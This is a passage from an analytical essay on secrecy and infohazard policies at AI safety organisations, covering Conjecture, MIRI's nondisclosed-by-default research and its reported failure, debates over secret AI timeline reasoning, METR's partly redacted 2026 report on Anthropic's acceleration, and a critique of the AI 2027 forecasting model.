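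The rules made it much easier to start a secret than to end one.

| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| New project becomes secret | The coordinator, who had to accept unless he could justify a refusal |
| Existing project becomes secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |
| Secret project becomes private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private project becomes public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

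Conjecture's policy was to start any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities as a secret. One doubtful member could then keep it secret forever, which is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues described. Conjecture also told staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which reduces the risk of a leak but leaves less of a record for anyone who later wants to check whether the secrecy was justified.

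Conjecture foresaw the status problem. Its policy says that access to a secret is "by no means a sign of social status", and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one does not. It also warns employees against bragging, "especially to romantic interests", which suggests that Conjecture expected secrets to impress people. Even if employees follow the rule and don't boast, their colleagues can still notice who gets invited to which meetings.

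In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023), two anonymous critics, one a technical AI safety researcher, found Conjecture's new research direction hard to evaluate because the company was withholding details under its infohazard policy. The direction, cognitive emulation, aims to build AI that reasons in human-like steps. The critics also worried that only Leahy could see everything the company was doing, so its own staff might not know whether it was adding to the risk from AI. They suggested showing the plan to a small pool of trusted researchers.

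Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. It said it had discussed its strategy in August 2022 with about fifteen people who recommended grants, and called this a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. It also said it would debate anyone. It conceded that its research output had been weak, which it had already admitted in public. That admission counts against the idea that the company used secrecy to hide its failures.

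But the August discussions were about three months before the switch to cognitive emulation, so they probably did not cover the plan the critics wanted to see. Conjecture's hazard policy did stop outsiders from assessing a plan they suspected was weak. Nobody outside the company can say whether the details were dangerous. The case may also be unusual, since Conjecture said no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy.

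### A veto for each claimant

Conjecture's rules applied only to its staff and collaborators. A LessWrong post, *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, proposed that everyone concerned about AI risk should keep information secret if the researcher who shared it considers it dangerous, even if they think that researcher is wrong.

The argument starts from the fact that alignment researchers disagree widely about how AI will go wrong. Somebody's account is probably close to the truth, but nobody knows whose. If people feel free to share ideas that they consider safe but others consider dangerous, the ideas that really are dangerous will get out too. Or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them, and each group will end up in an echo chamber.

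In the post's example, a researcher hears a supposedly dangerous idea, finds it preposterous, and would like to publish a refutation, but can't under the norm. Someone with a bad idea can therefore silence a critic by confiding in them. The critic could refuse to listen, but then they wouldn't know what to refute.

The post limits this veto by letting you discuss an idea that you already knew or that your own research later leads you to. A stranger therefore cannot forbid you to mention birds by declaring them hazardous. One commenter still worried that if Alice told you about her research, Bob could forbid you to discuss it because he thought it dangerous. The post's author replied that only Alice's view would count. The commenter then proposed a clearer rule, that you should not share something before a certain date if you would not have known it before then without being told.

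Attaching a date means the duty to keep quiet eventually ends, much as a secret in Bakerlee and Alexanian's model loses its value once other people would have found it. But the listener has to guess the date. Hearing the idea may also lead them towards it, and they may then sincerely believe they found it independently. The post acknowledges this weakness.

The norm is reasonable as a rule about confidences, and one commenter called it "pretty standard" for any secret. Critics can protect themselves by asking beforehand what they will be free to say afterwards. Saying "I have heard the idea, and I think somebody has already tried it" would usually reveal very little. It would also introduce a penalty for false claims, which Millidge says does not currently exist.

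### Does the concept itself point to a conflict?

Millidge mostly explains bad hazard claims as honest mistakes. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who has also criticised secrecy about AI timelines, suspects a conflict of interest. She argues that true information seldom harms people who all want the same thing, so if a community treats infohazards as an important concept, that is some evidence that its members' interests conflict, perhaps without their admitting it.

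Her argument relies on a standard theorem that an ideal agent cannot expect to lose by learning a fact. Such an agent has stable preferences, revises its probabilities correctly, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give $100,000 to a project that depends on an untested idea. If the idea works, which the donor thinks is 40 per cent likely, the gift will do $200,000 worth of good, a net gain of $100,000. If it fails, the donor loses the $100,000. Giving without knowing whether it works has an expected value of 0.4 × 100,000 − 0.6 × 100,000, or −$20,000, so the donor does better by not giving, which has a value of zero. A donor who first learns whether the idea works will give only if it does, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 100,000, or $40,000.

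The general proof works the same way. Let P(w) be the agent's probability that the world is in state w, and u(w, a) its payoff from action a in that state.

1. Without the fact, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Call this action a\*. Its expected payoff is V = Σ P(w) u(w, a\*), summed over all the states.
2. The fact could turn out in several ways. If it turns out to be o, the agent revises its probabilities to P(w | o) and picks the best action for those.
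3. The agent could still pick a\*. Whatever it picks must therefore have an expected payoff, given o, at least as high as that of a\*.
4. Now average over every way the fact could turn out, weighting each by its probability P(o). An agent that stuck to a\* throughout would still average V, because Σ P(o) P(w | o) = P(w). The agent that uses the fact does at least as well for every o, so it must average at least V.

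The theorem is about expectations, so a true fact can still mislead an agent on a particular occasion.

The proof fails when several agents are involved, because it treats the payoff from a\* as fixed. If other people learn the fact too, they may act differently and change that payoff. In Taylor's example, Alice and Bob are playing StarCraft, a game in which players build armies and fight, and Alice is building many units of one kind. If Bob finds out, he can prepare, which makes Alice's plan worse. Bob gains from the information, as the theorem implies, but Alice loses.

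Information can also harm people who share a goal, though Taylor found it harder to come up with a case. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. If they know only Carol's café, they both go there. But if each sees a billboard for Derek's café, which is equally good, and chooses between the two at random, they will meet only half the time. The problem disappears if one café is clearly better, so Taylor treats this as an edge case.

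Taylor also counted 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's typology and sorted them by whether the harm depends on a conflict.

| What the harm involves | Number of types |
|---|---|
| Clearly an adversary | 12 |
| An adversary in some situations | 5 |
| Possibly an adversary | 2 |
| People with different interests | 2 |
| Mostly people who fall short of the ideal agent | 12 |

The last row includes spoilers, which do harm because real people enjoy suspense. By this count, 21 of the 33 types involve at least a possible conflict. The exact total depends on where embarrassment is counted, because Taylor's labels put it in both the second row and the last. She also conceded that counting proves little, since Bostrom's examples may have come from a biased process.

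Taylor's suspicion seems most justified when somebody withholds a fact for the listener's own good. The theorem implies that such cases should be rare, and she notes that the person withholding the fact chose to know it and seldom regrets learning it. Cult leaders may tell followers that they are not ready for some information, which leaves the followers without what they need to judge the leaders, including whether the secrecy is good for them. She also describes a large technology company that forbids its engineers to read the European Union's privacy law and has lawyers write them guidelines instead. The guidelines may be easier to follow, but the ban also lets the company say that it did not knowingly break the law.

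AI safety researchers usually make a different kind of claim, that a third party would misuse the information. Several of Taylor's 12 clearly adversarial types fit that description. In the data hazard and the idea hazard, for example, the adversary is someone who would use a technology maliciously. A biologist who hides the design of a pathogen is in conflict with terrorists, but that is hardly evidence of a conflict with a critic, who presumably doesn't want an epidemic either. The biologist would have to keep the design secret whether or not they welcomed criticism.

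The same point applies to the collectively dangerous information that Yudkowsky wanted to rename in *Don’t use infohazard for collectively destructive info*. Anyone who hears it may gain at everybody else's expense, whether they are the holder's friend or critic. Information that would embarrass its holder is the obvious exception, because there the critic is the adversary. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists fear of bad publicity and concern about hazards among the possible reasons AI companies keep safety research internal.

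The people who could misuse an idea are also harder to separate from its critics in AI than in biology. A terrorist is unlikely to be the best judge of a biosecurity paper, but the people who could misuse a capabilities insight are machine-learning researchers, who are also the most likely to know that somebody tried the idea years ago and it failed. Conjecture told its staff to be especially careful around capabilities engineers and people "who do not take infohazards seriously", a description that could easily cover critics of the policy. That advice is sensible for preventing leaks, but it means the company would share least with the people most likely to find its mistakes, even if nobody there wanted to avoid criticism.

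## What happened when MIRI stopped publishing by default?

Outsiders never found out whether Conjecture's hidden plan was any good, but MIRI announced its secrecy in advance, gave its reasons, and reported two years later that its main private project had largely failed. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent group of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

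### What MIRI kept private

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, set out the policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", in a post that November. MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

The policy mattered most for a group of projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and people struggle to tell what the finished network is aiming at. MIRI wanted an equally widely applicable foundation for AI, designed from the start so that its builders could understand and direct it. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas.

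Soares described the goal as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten but not at twenty, because by then he had learned the concepts mathematicians had worked out. He thought the field's ideas about "aiming" a powerful AI at a task were still similarly confused. MIRI's best-known earlier result of this kind was logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

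Outsiders would find such progress hard to judge even if they could read about it. Soares expected most of them to regard the work as academic, and he admitted that the case for it depended mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to back them up.

### Five reasons, one of them a hazard

Soares gave five short reasons for the policy. Most of them would apply equally well to research that could not hurt anyone.

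| Reason Soares gave | Would it apply to harmless research? |
|---|---|
| MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future | Yes |
| Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders | Yes |
| Research goes faster without writing for, or justifying intuitions to, a wide audience | Yes |
| The work might lead to capabilities insights, and researchers think more freely when they need not worry about this | No, unless they worry needlessly |
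| Researchers can share ideas internally first and judge the danger before wider release | Only while they suspect a danger |

He explained the danger with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with an upper and a lower bound, to show how large the error in a calculation could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, somebody might use them years later to build more powerful AI. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of result it had.

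This is only the outline of a threat model. It identifies capabilities researchers as the people who might do harm, but not the steps from any particular result to that harm. In Convergence Analysis's terms, it describes a "potential" information hazard. It also gives no obvious date for ending the silence, since almost any deep idea could lead somewhere in ten years, and Soares accepted that the delays might be very long.

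The two reasons also depend on different assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Soares said the danger would matter less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence capabilities research. But being in a hurry is a good reason for secrecy mainly if AGI is close. He could consistently give both reasons because MIRI's staff disagreed about timing and he wanted a policy that would be safe either way. Anyone who is confident about when AGI will arrive, though, should find at least one of them weak.

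The claim about thinking more freely came from experience. Soares reported that he and other researchers flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, people said their brainstorming went further. These self-reports come from people who had chosen to work this way, but they are believable, and the privacy would have helped MIRI even when the fears later looked "paranoid or silly". They support a private period before publication, but the need to think freely doesn't explain why a result stays private after someone has examined it and found it harmless.

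The third reason is closest to what critics such as Millidge object to. Soares expected more insights "if we aren't feeling pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much of electromagnetism intuitively but could not formalise it. James Clerk Maxwell later turned that intuition into a few equations, and most scientists could sensibly wait for those. But a researcher with a bad intuition would also welcome not having to justify it. MIRI could have replaced the wide audience with a small expert one. The policy allowed this and invited interested researchers to get in touch, but it did not require anyone outside MIRI to look at the work.

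Soares said openly that he expected MIRI to find it harder to recruit and raise money, get less feedback from other scientists, help them less, and spend effort on keeping secrets. He called these drawbacks substantial and expected MIRI to suffer most of them in full. He also said he was describing his beliefs, not offering an argument that should persuade every rational person. Axios mentioned only the fear of helping to create an uncontrolled superintelligence, so its readers could have thought this was the policy's only motive, when it had several.

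### Could donors judge it?

Larks, an analyst, reviewed AI safety organisations each year for potential donors. The usual method was to compare an organisation's output with its budget, but MIRI was keeping much of its output private while its budget grew from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019.

In the 2019 review, Larks accepted that secrecy might be necessary because the field had enough hazards to justify it, researchers who had to publish might avoid risky but important questions, and nobody should have to disclose something prematurely to get funding. But Larks did not think donors could give money to people merely because they said they were doing good. MIRI might have produced nothing worth publishing. Its staff might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or they might be hiding something bad. They seemed intelligent and presumably believed in their work, but talented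 teams have spent years in isolation on pointless projects. Larks also worried that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive to newcomers.

One possible answer was for donors to trust the researchers' characters. Larks thought this would require people of impeccable honesty whose moral code donors understood, and did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard.

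Ben Pace replied that he did not worry about abuse in MIRI's case. He found it funny that Larks both suspected MIRI of having no good research and complained that it was hiding the best research in the field. (A donor who can't see the work has reason to worry about both possibilities.) He mainly argued that secrecy had removed less scrutiny than it seemed to. Most of academia and industry had never been interested in MIRI's work. A few people, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it and mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Pace doubted that they could have shown that it would fail.

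But outside scrutiny had mattered at least once, when a handful of expert readers apparently changed a major funder's mind about MIRI's research. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had evaluated the research and donated a substantial sum because it liked the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's earlier work had been very low. He therefore wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

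Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded and who published most of it, argued instead that donors can judge an organisation by what it publishes, even if it also does private work. Kosoy compared secret research to management overhead. Donors would prefer no overhead, all else being equal, but a charity with high overheads can still achieve more per dollar than a leaner one.

Kosoy's rule is useful because donors can apply it without trusting anybody. They count the hidden work as worth nothing and judge whether the visible work justifies the whole budget. But the rule doesn't show whether the hidden programme is any good, and MIRI itself later described its public work as unrepresentative of its research as a whole. If the visible work did not justify the budget, a donor who still wanted to give would have to rely on trust.

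### Who paid for the secret years?

MIRI's largest funder seems to have done roughly that. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 for general support. It saw the advantages and disadvantages much as it had in earlier write-ups, and it set the amount by combining committee members' judgements. The published explanation contains no assessment of the undisclosed research. The members may have learned something in private, but other donors could not use the grant as evidence that an expert had reviewed and approved the work.

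It was the biggest grant MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, including the rest of an earlier grant, or about 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budgets. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had predicted, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. By December, MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million.

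Soares had warned that secrecy would make fundraising harder. MIRI might have raised even more if it had stayed open, but it could clearly bear any loss. One EA Forum commenter gave a likely reason. They accepted MIRI's silence because it had explained its policy in detail and had earned their trust with its past research, but they were sceptical of people who published nothing and had no such record. That is a sensible way to allocate trust, but it means that an established group can keep its support for years because of its reputation, while a newcomer with equally good unpublished research cannot.

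### "Largely failed"

MIRI (2020) reported in December that the 2017 projects had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others moved on to new experiments.

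This announcement counts against the idea that MIRI's leaders used secrecy to hide failure. No outsider could have contradicted them if they had kept calling the research promising. The admission carried little immediate financial risk, because Open Philanthropy had already committed its money for 2021. But MIRI also cancelled its usual winter fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

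MIRI had given a milder warning a year earlier, when it described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflect how much they like to sell. Pace disagreed, saying that a somewhat negative report did not look like salesmanship. He was right to take the warning seriously. He had also said that without such reports he would have feared learning, about five years later, that MIRI had long suspected the research was doomed.

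Of Larks's three rival explanations, the first, that MIRI may have had little worth publishing, fits the outcome best. But it can't fully explain why MIRI adopted the policy in 2018, when its leaders were still enthusiastic. They may have sincerely overestimated how promising their secrets were, which is close to the second explanation. Nothing in the announcement supports the third.

The secrecy still meant that outsiders learned almost nothing from the failure. They had to take MIRI's word that the research had failed, just as they had taken its word that the research was promising. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should avoid it, but if MIRI had carried it out badly, someone else might want to try again. Soares could not say which was true, and nobody outside MIRI had enough information to form an opinion.

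### Would open review have found the problem sooner?

Outside criticism might have ended the 2017 projects sooner, though perhaps not by much, if at all. Soares gave up because the work was going too slowly, and the people doing it were well placed to notice that. Outsiders had doubted MIRI's earlier theoretical work for years without changing its direction. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI grantmaking, had put the chance that this earlier work would be very helpful at around 10 per cent, and MIRI had carried on.

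But unlike the old theory, the new projects involved building software. A competent engineer can often see that a program does not work, or that someone has tried the approach before, without sharing the author's philosophy. Outside readers would have had a fair chance of spotting any fault in how MIRI carried out the research, but less chance of showing that the underlying theory was hopeless.

Open review would therefore probably have done more to explain why the secret projects failed than to reveal the failure sooner. Revealing it even a little sooner would still have been valuable, since MIRI spent more than $13 million over 2019 and 2020. Not all of that went to the secret projects, but MIRI called them its largest focus.

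### An account from inside

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described secrecy among its staff in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) She left before the 2018 policy, so she describes the earlier culture, not how the policy worked in practice.

Taylor wrote that many colleagues were working on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. Managers told researchers not to ask one another about their work, because someone on a secret project might have to admit that it existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that discussing the subject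 openly would make it arrive sooner.

In a second post that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor argued that MIRI asked staff and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance but withheld the evidence for them as dangerous. "The information necessary to evaluate the justification for that suppression was itself suppressed," she wrote. She thought secret knowledge could still be verified, as when mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods secret but proved they had them by winning public contests. In her view, MIRI's leaders used an impression of superior knowledge to dismiss people who disagreed, but had not demonstrated such knowledge by winning any bets or arguments.

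Soares replied to the first post that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood about several conversations. He replied to the second on LessWrong, writing that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

Soares and Taylor disagreed about where the rule on secret projects came from. Soares recalled that researchers wanted to do some closed work, then argued endlessly about what each project could keep private, including its members' names. He said he told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they would get back to research. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting. She said she had complained about it and that it might have changed afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the rule, but said that Yudkowsky had recently not disputed that it was once the policy.

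Taylor and Soares also disagreed about how much he had claimed to know. Taylor wrote that he had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, had refused on safety grounds to say how they fitted together, and had encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares said that when she confidently predicted that AGI was a long way off, he replied in exasperation that the missing ideas could already be in print for all anyone knew. He denied claiming to have identified them. Taylor edited her post to record this, but said that her original reading had been reasonable.

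Taylor cited the 2020 announcement as confirmation that he had not known how to build AGI. The announcement is weak evidence, because MIRI's failed project was to find a *safe* foundation for AGI, and someone could fail at that while knowing of an unsafe one. She allowed for this possibility but pointed out that nothing had emerged to support it.

One reader thought any given paraphrase by Taylor probably misrepresented what the speaker had meant. Another accepted keeping ideas off the public internet, but thought it made no sense for MIRI to hide them from its own researchers, who presumably understood the danger. Much of the argument was about Taylor's mental health crisis in 2017. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributed it largely to the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics, which Taylor disputed. Whether or not he was right, his explanation would not settle whether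 researchers were free to discuss their projects.

The most relevant parts of Taylor's account are among the less contested. Soares agreed that some projects were kept private and that researchers had discussed hiding even who worked on them. To the extent that colleagues couldn't ask about one another's work, MIRI lost internal as well as outside criticism. Taylor did not believe the private research was as good as MIRI's earlier public work, though she admitted that disillusionment might have affected her judgement. Outsiders cannot tell whether she was right without seeing the research.

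### From silence to public argument

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's job was research, not outreach. But in its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had decided in 2023 to put policy and communications ahead of research, and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It has argued publicly for a halt ever since.

MIRI said it changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected after the release of ChatGPT. It did not present the change as regret about secrecy. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. MIRI also came to see candid communication as a good default, at least for its arguments about risk. The update included a poll of its researchers, whose median forecast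 was that AGI would arrive in nine years. If Taylor's account is right, people at MIRI had once considered a blog post about when AGI would arrive too dangerous.

The update admits that the alignment field had made little progress, "including at MIRI", but it announces no release of the withheld technical research, and MIRI does not appear to have published most of it since. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem MIRI had already described publicly, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Pace later cited the solution as an example of a result he would be sad not to see written up.

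MIRI's original reasons for silence have weakened. Researchers who have stopped working on a project no longer need protection from distraction. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI's ideas were less likely to affect capabilities if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. By 2024 some of MIRI's staff thought it more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms, which is close to the situation he described. An abandoned idea might still contain something dangerous, and writing up old work takes time that MIRI may prefer to spend on its campaign. But a short account of why the programme failed would take far less time than a full set of papers. It could help other researchers decide whether to try the approach again without revealing the details of any result that MIRI still considers hazardous.

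## Did secrecy keep AI forecasts and strategy from being tested?

Before she wrote about MIRI by name, Jessica Taylor attacked secrecy about timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Her 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, came out the year after MIRI stopped publishing by default. It describes the reasoning of an unnamed AI organisation, which believed that advanced AI was probably near but kept many of its reasons secret because it thought they would help somebody build it even sooner.

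All of this could be true, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to examine, a complaint Millidge later made about hazard claims in general. Donors and young researchers choosing a career have to decide long before anyone can see whether the forecast was right.

### What the commenters replied

Taylor mainly argued that several pressures push people towards predicting AI soon, whether or not they notice. One commenter objected that she used words like "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning, and said he could imagine an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Another pointed out that prominent AI researchers were publicly saying AGI was far away. Some of them had lived through earlier funding collapses and thought short timelines sounded like hype. If the pressures ran both ways, showing that one existed could not settle when AI would arrive.

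Another reply addressed Taylor's statement that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon convincing. The commenter gave a hypothetical example in which Alice avoids talking about biological weapons because terrorists might take an interest. A sceptic who thinks her fears are overblown writes a post arguing that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. Alice could refute him by listing the steps, but the list would do more harm than his mistake, so she says nothing and his readers see an argument that nobody has answered.

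The example shows that a cautious person's silence is weak evidence that they have no reply. But someone with no good answer would also stay silent. The commenter saw no obvious solution, since open discussion can do real harm, but nobody should be able to "hijack the group epistemology" by objecting to what others make public.

For AI, the worry was that explaining why one expects AGI soon could also show others how to build it. If somebody thinks timelines are short because two existing technologies would fit together neatly, saying so invites others to combine them. A strategy can also reveal facts. The same discussion included the story of the American Space Shuttle, which officials justified as a way to save money. Soviet planners could see that it wouldn't, inferred that it must have a secret use, and built a copy so that they would be ready when the Americans revealed that use.

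There was no secret use, so the Soviet Union wasted its money. But the story is a problem for the organisation in Taylor's essay, because if rivals can learn from a confident decision with no good public explanation, then announcing that AGI is near for secret reasons is itself an attention hazard. An organisation that took this danger seriously would have grounds not to reveal that it had secret reasons.

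### Publishing the estimate without the reasons

One commenter proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish the probability they give to AGI arriving by each date, say what percentage of their view rests on technical reasons they won't share, and explain the rest, such as arguments from how long comparable technologies have taken. The commenter thought there would be very little downside to forecasters saying which kinds of reasoning they find persuasive.

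A single percentage doesn't show how much of a forecast rests on secret reasons, so it would be clearer to publish the forecast twice, with and without them. Suppose a forecaster named Tomas gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, but says he would give it 20 per cent on public evidence alone. His secret evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four, so he must think he was four times as likely to come across it if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't.

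Readers can now combine his claim with their own views.

| What the reader thinks | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Tomas is right about everything | 50 per cent |
| The secret evidence is worth nothing | 20 per cent |
| The secret evidence is equally likely to be sound or worthless | 35 per cent |
| The secret evidence is sound, but public evidence supports only 5 per cent | 17 per cent |

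The last row of the split shows that a reader can trust Tomas completely about his secret and still end up far below 50 per cent, because they disagree about evidence that anyone can discuss. The calculation assumes that the secret doesn't overlap with the public evidence. If Tomas publishes many forecasts in this form, readers can also check whether the versions that use secrets are more accurate.

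Nobody can check the factor of four itself. A sudden jump in the forecast could also tip off competitors, as news of Ines's tenfold saving might. Tomas could reduce that risk by updating the forecast on a fixed schedule.

### The same structure in 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a finding relevant to AI forecasts that resembles the reasoning Taylor described. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

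METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers still had more information than in 2019, and the arrangement was close to the commenter's compromise. People from outside the company had seen the evidence and gave a numerical estimate with a range. METR also had the right to say when a finding depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

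Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic who thought the redacted report "is missing too much", and said that outsiders mostly don't know how convincing the data are. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell which was decisive. The same problem arises with other capabilities insights that are also commercial assets.

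### Being right and being believable

The people who said in 2019 that the world was underrating AI were right about the direction of AI progress. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay returned six years later and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The commenter now thought the boosters had been directionally correct, regardless of their incentives and despite some bad arguments.

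The strongest version of the forecast hasn't come true yet, but well-informed people expect it to soon. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, responded to the METR report within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

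Outsiders had no good reason to believe the secretive organisation in 2019, and later progress doesn't change what evidence donors had then. That progress also doesn't show that the secret reasons were good. If the organisation expected AGI to come from one technique and progress came from another, its forecast was right by luck, and its secret reasons would be a poor guide to what happens next.

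An insider's claim about secret information is still some evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger thezvi was surprised that so many people found the METR report surprising. People inside the companies, thezvi argued, had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that their secret information pointed to short timelines, so outsiders should have expected anyone who saw that information to react the same way.

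How much insiders' claims of rapid acceleration should move a listener depends on how often insiders would make them if they were false. In an invented example, a listener gives rapid acceleration a 30 per cent chance. If insiders would announce it 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, their announcement raises the listener's estimate only to 39 per cent. If an outside team would report it 90 per cent of the time when it was real but only 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, its report raises the estimate to 66 per cent. Someone could therefore reasonably give the insiders' claims little weight and still take METR seriously.

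The AI Futures Project's own forecasting error suggests that secrecy made a difference. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason for changing their minds. They might have done so sooner if Anthropic's public statements had been fuller. METR had compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

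Anthropic's hidden evidence pointed to faster progress than the public report did, whereas critics of secrecy usually worry that hidden evidence is weaker than its owners suggest. Outsiders were still misled about something that matters a great deal for safety. But some clues were public. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it released with its Opus 5.5 model, about six weeks before the METR report, as thezvi noted.

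The forecasts are still disputed, and the dispute is easiest to follow where companies have released data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The figures suggested that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in real research than influential charts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than those charts predicted.

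This doesn't refute METR's finding of an acceleration, which concerns a different company, Anthropic, and measures its overall pace of progress. Naam made little or no use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic had not published anything as detailed, so outsiders can't run the same test there.

### A forecast that anyone could check

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with research supplements and the code for its forecasting model. Because the code was public, outsiders could check it, and a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI went through its roughly 300 lines and wrote a detailed critique.

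The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its methods relied on time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate by how long a person would need for it. The authors gave about 40 per cent weight to a curve on which the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

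The physicist pointed out that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65), so the infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. On this curve, AI could therefore complete tasks of any length in under four years, whatever its starting time horizon. Another reader tested this by cutting the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

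A curve like this can be a fair approximation over a short period, and the authors said they switched methods once AI passed a certain threshold. The physicist objected that they had given little reason to choose it. A different curve fitted the historical data about equally well and predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, while the authors' type of curve predicted an infinite one.

The critique found several other faults.

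| Fault | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| They treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, although the result depended heavily on it | Added uncertainty in a later version |
| One argument for the accelerating curve pointed towards slower growth | Agreed to remove it |
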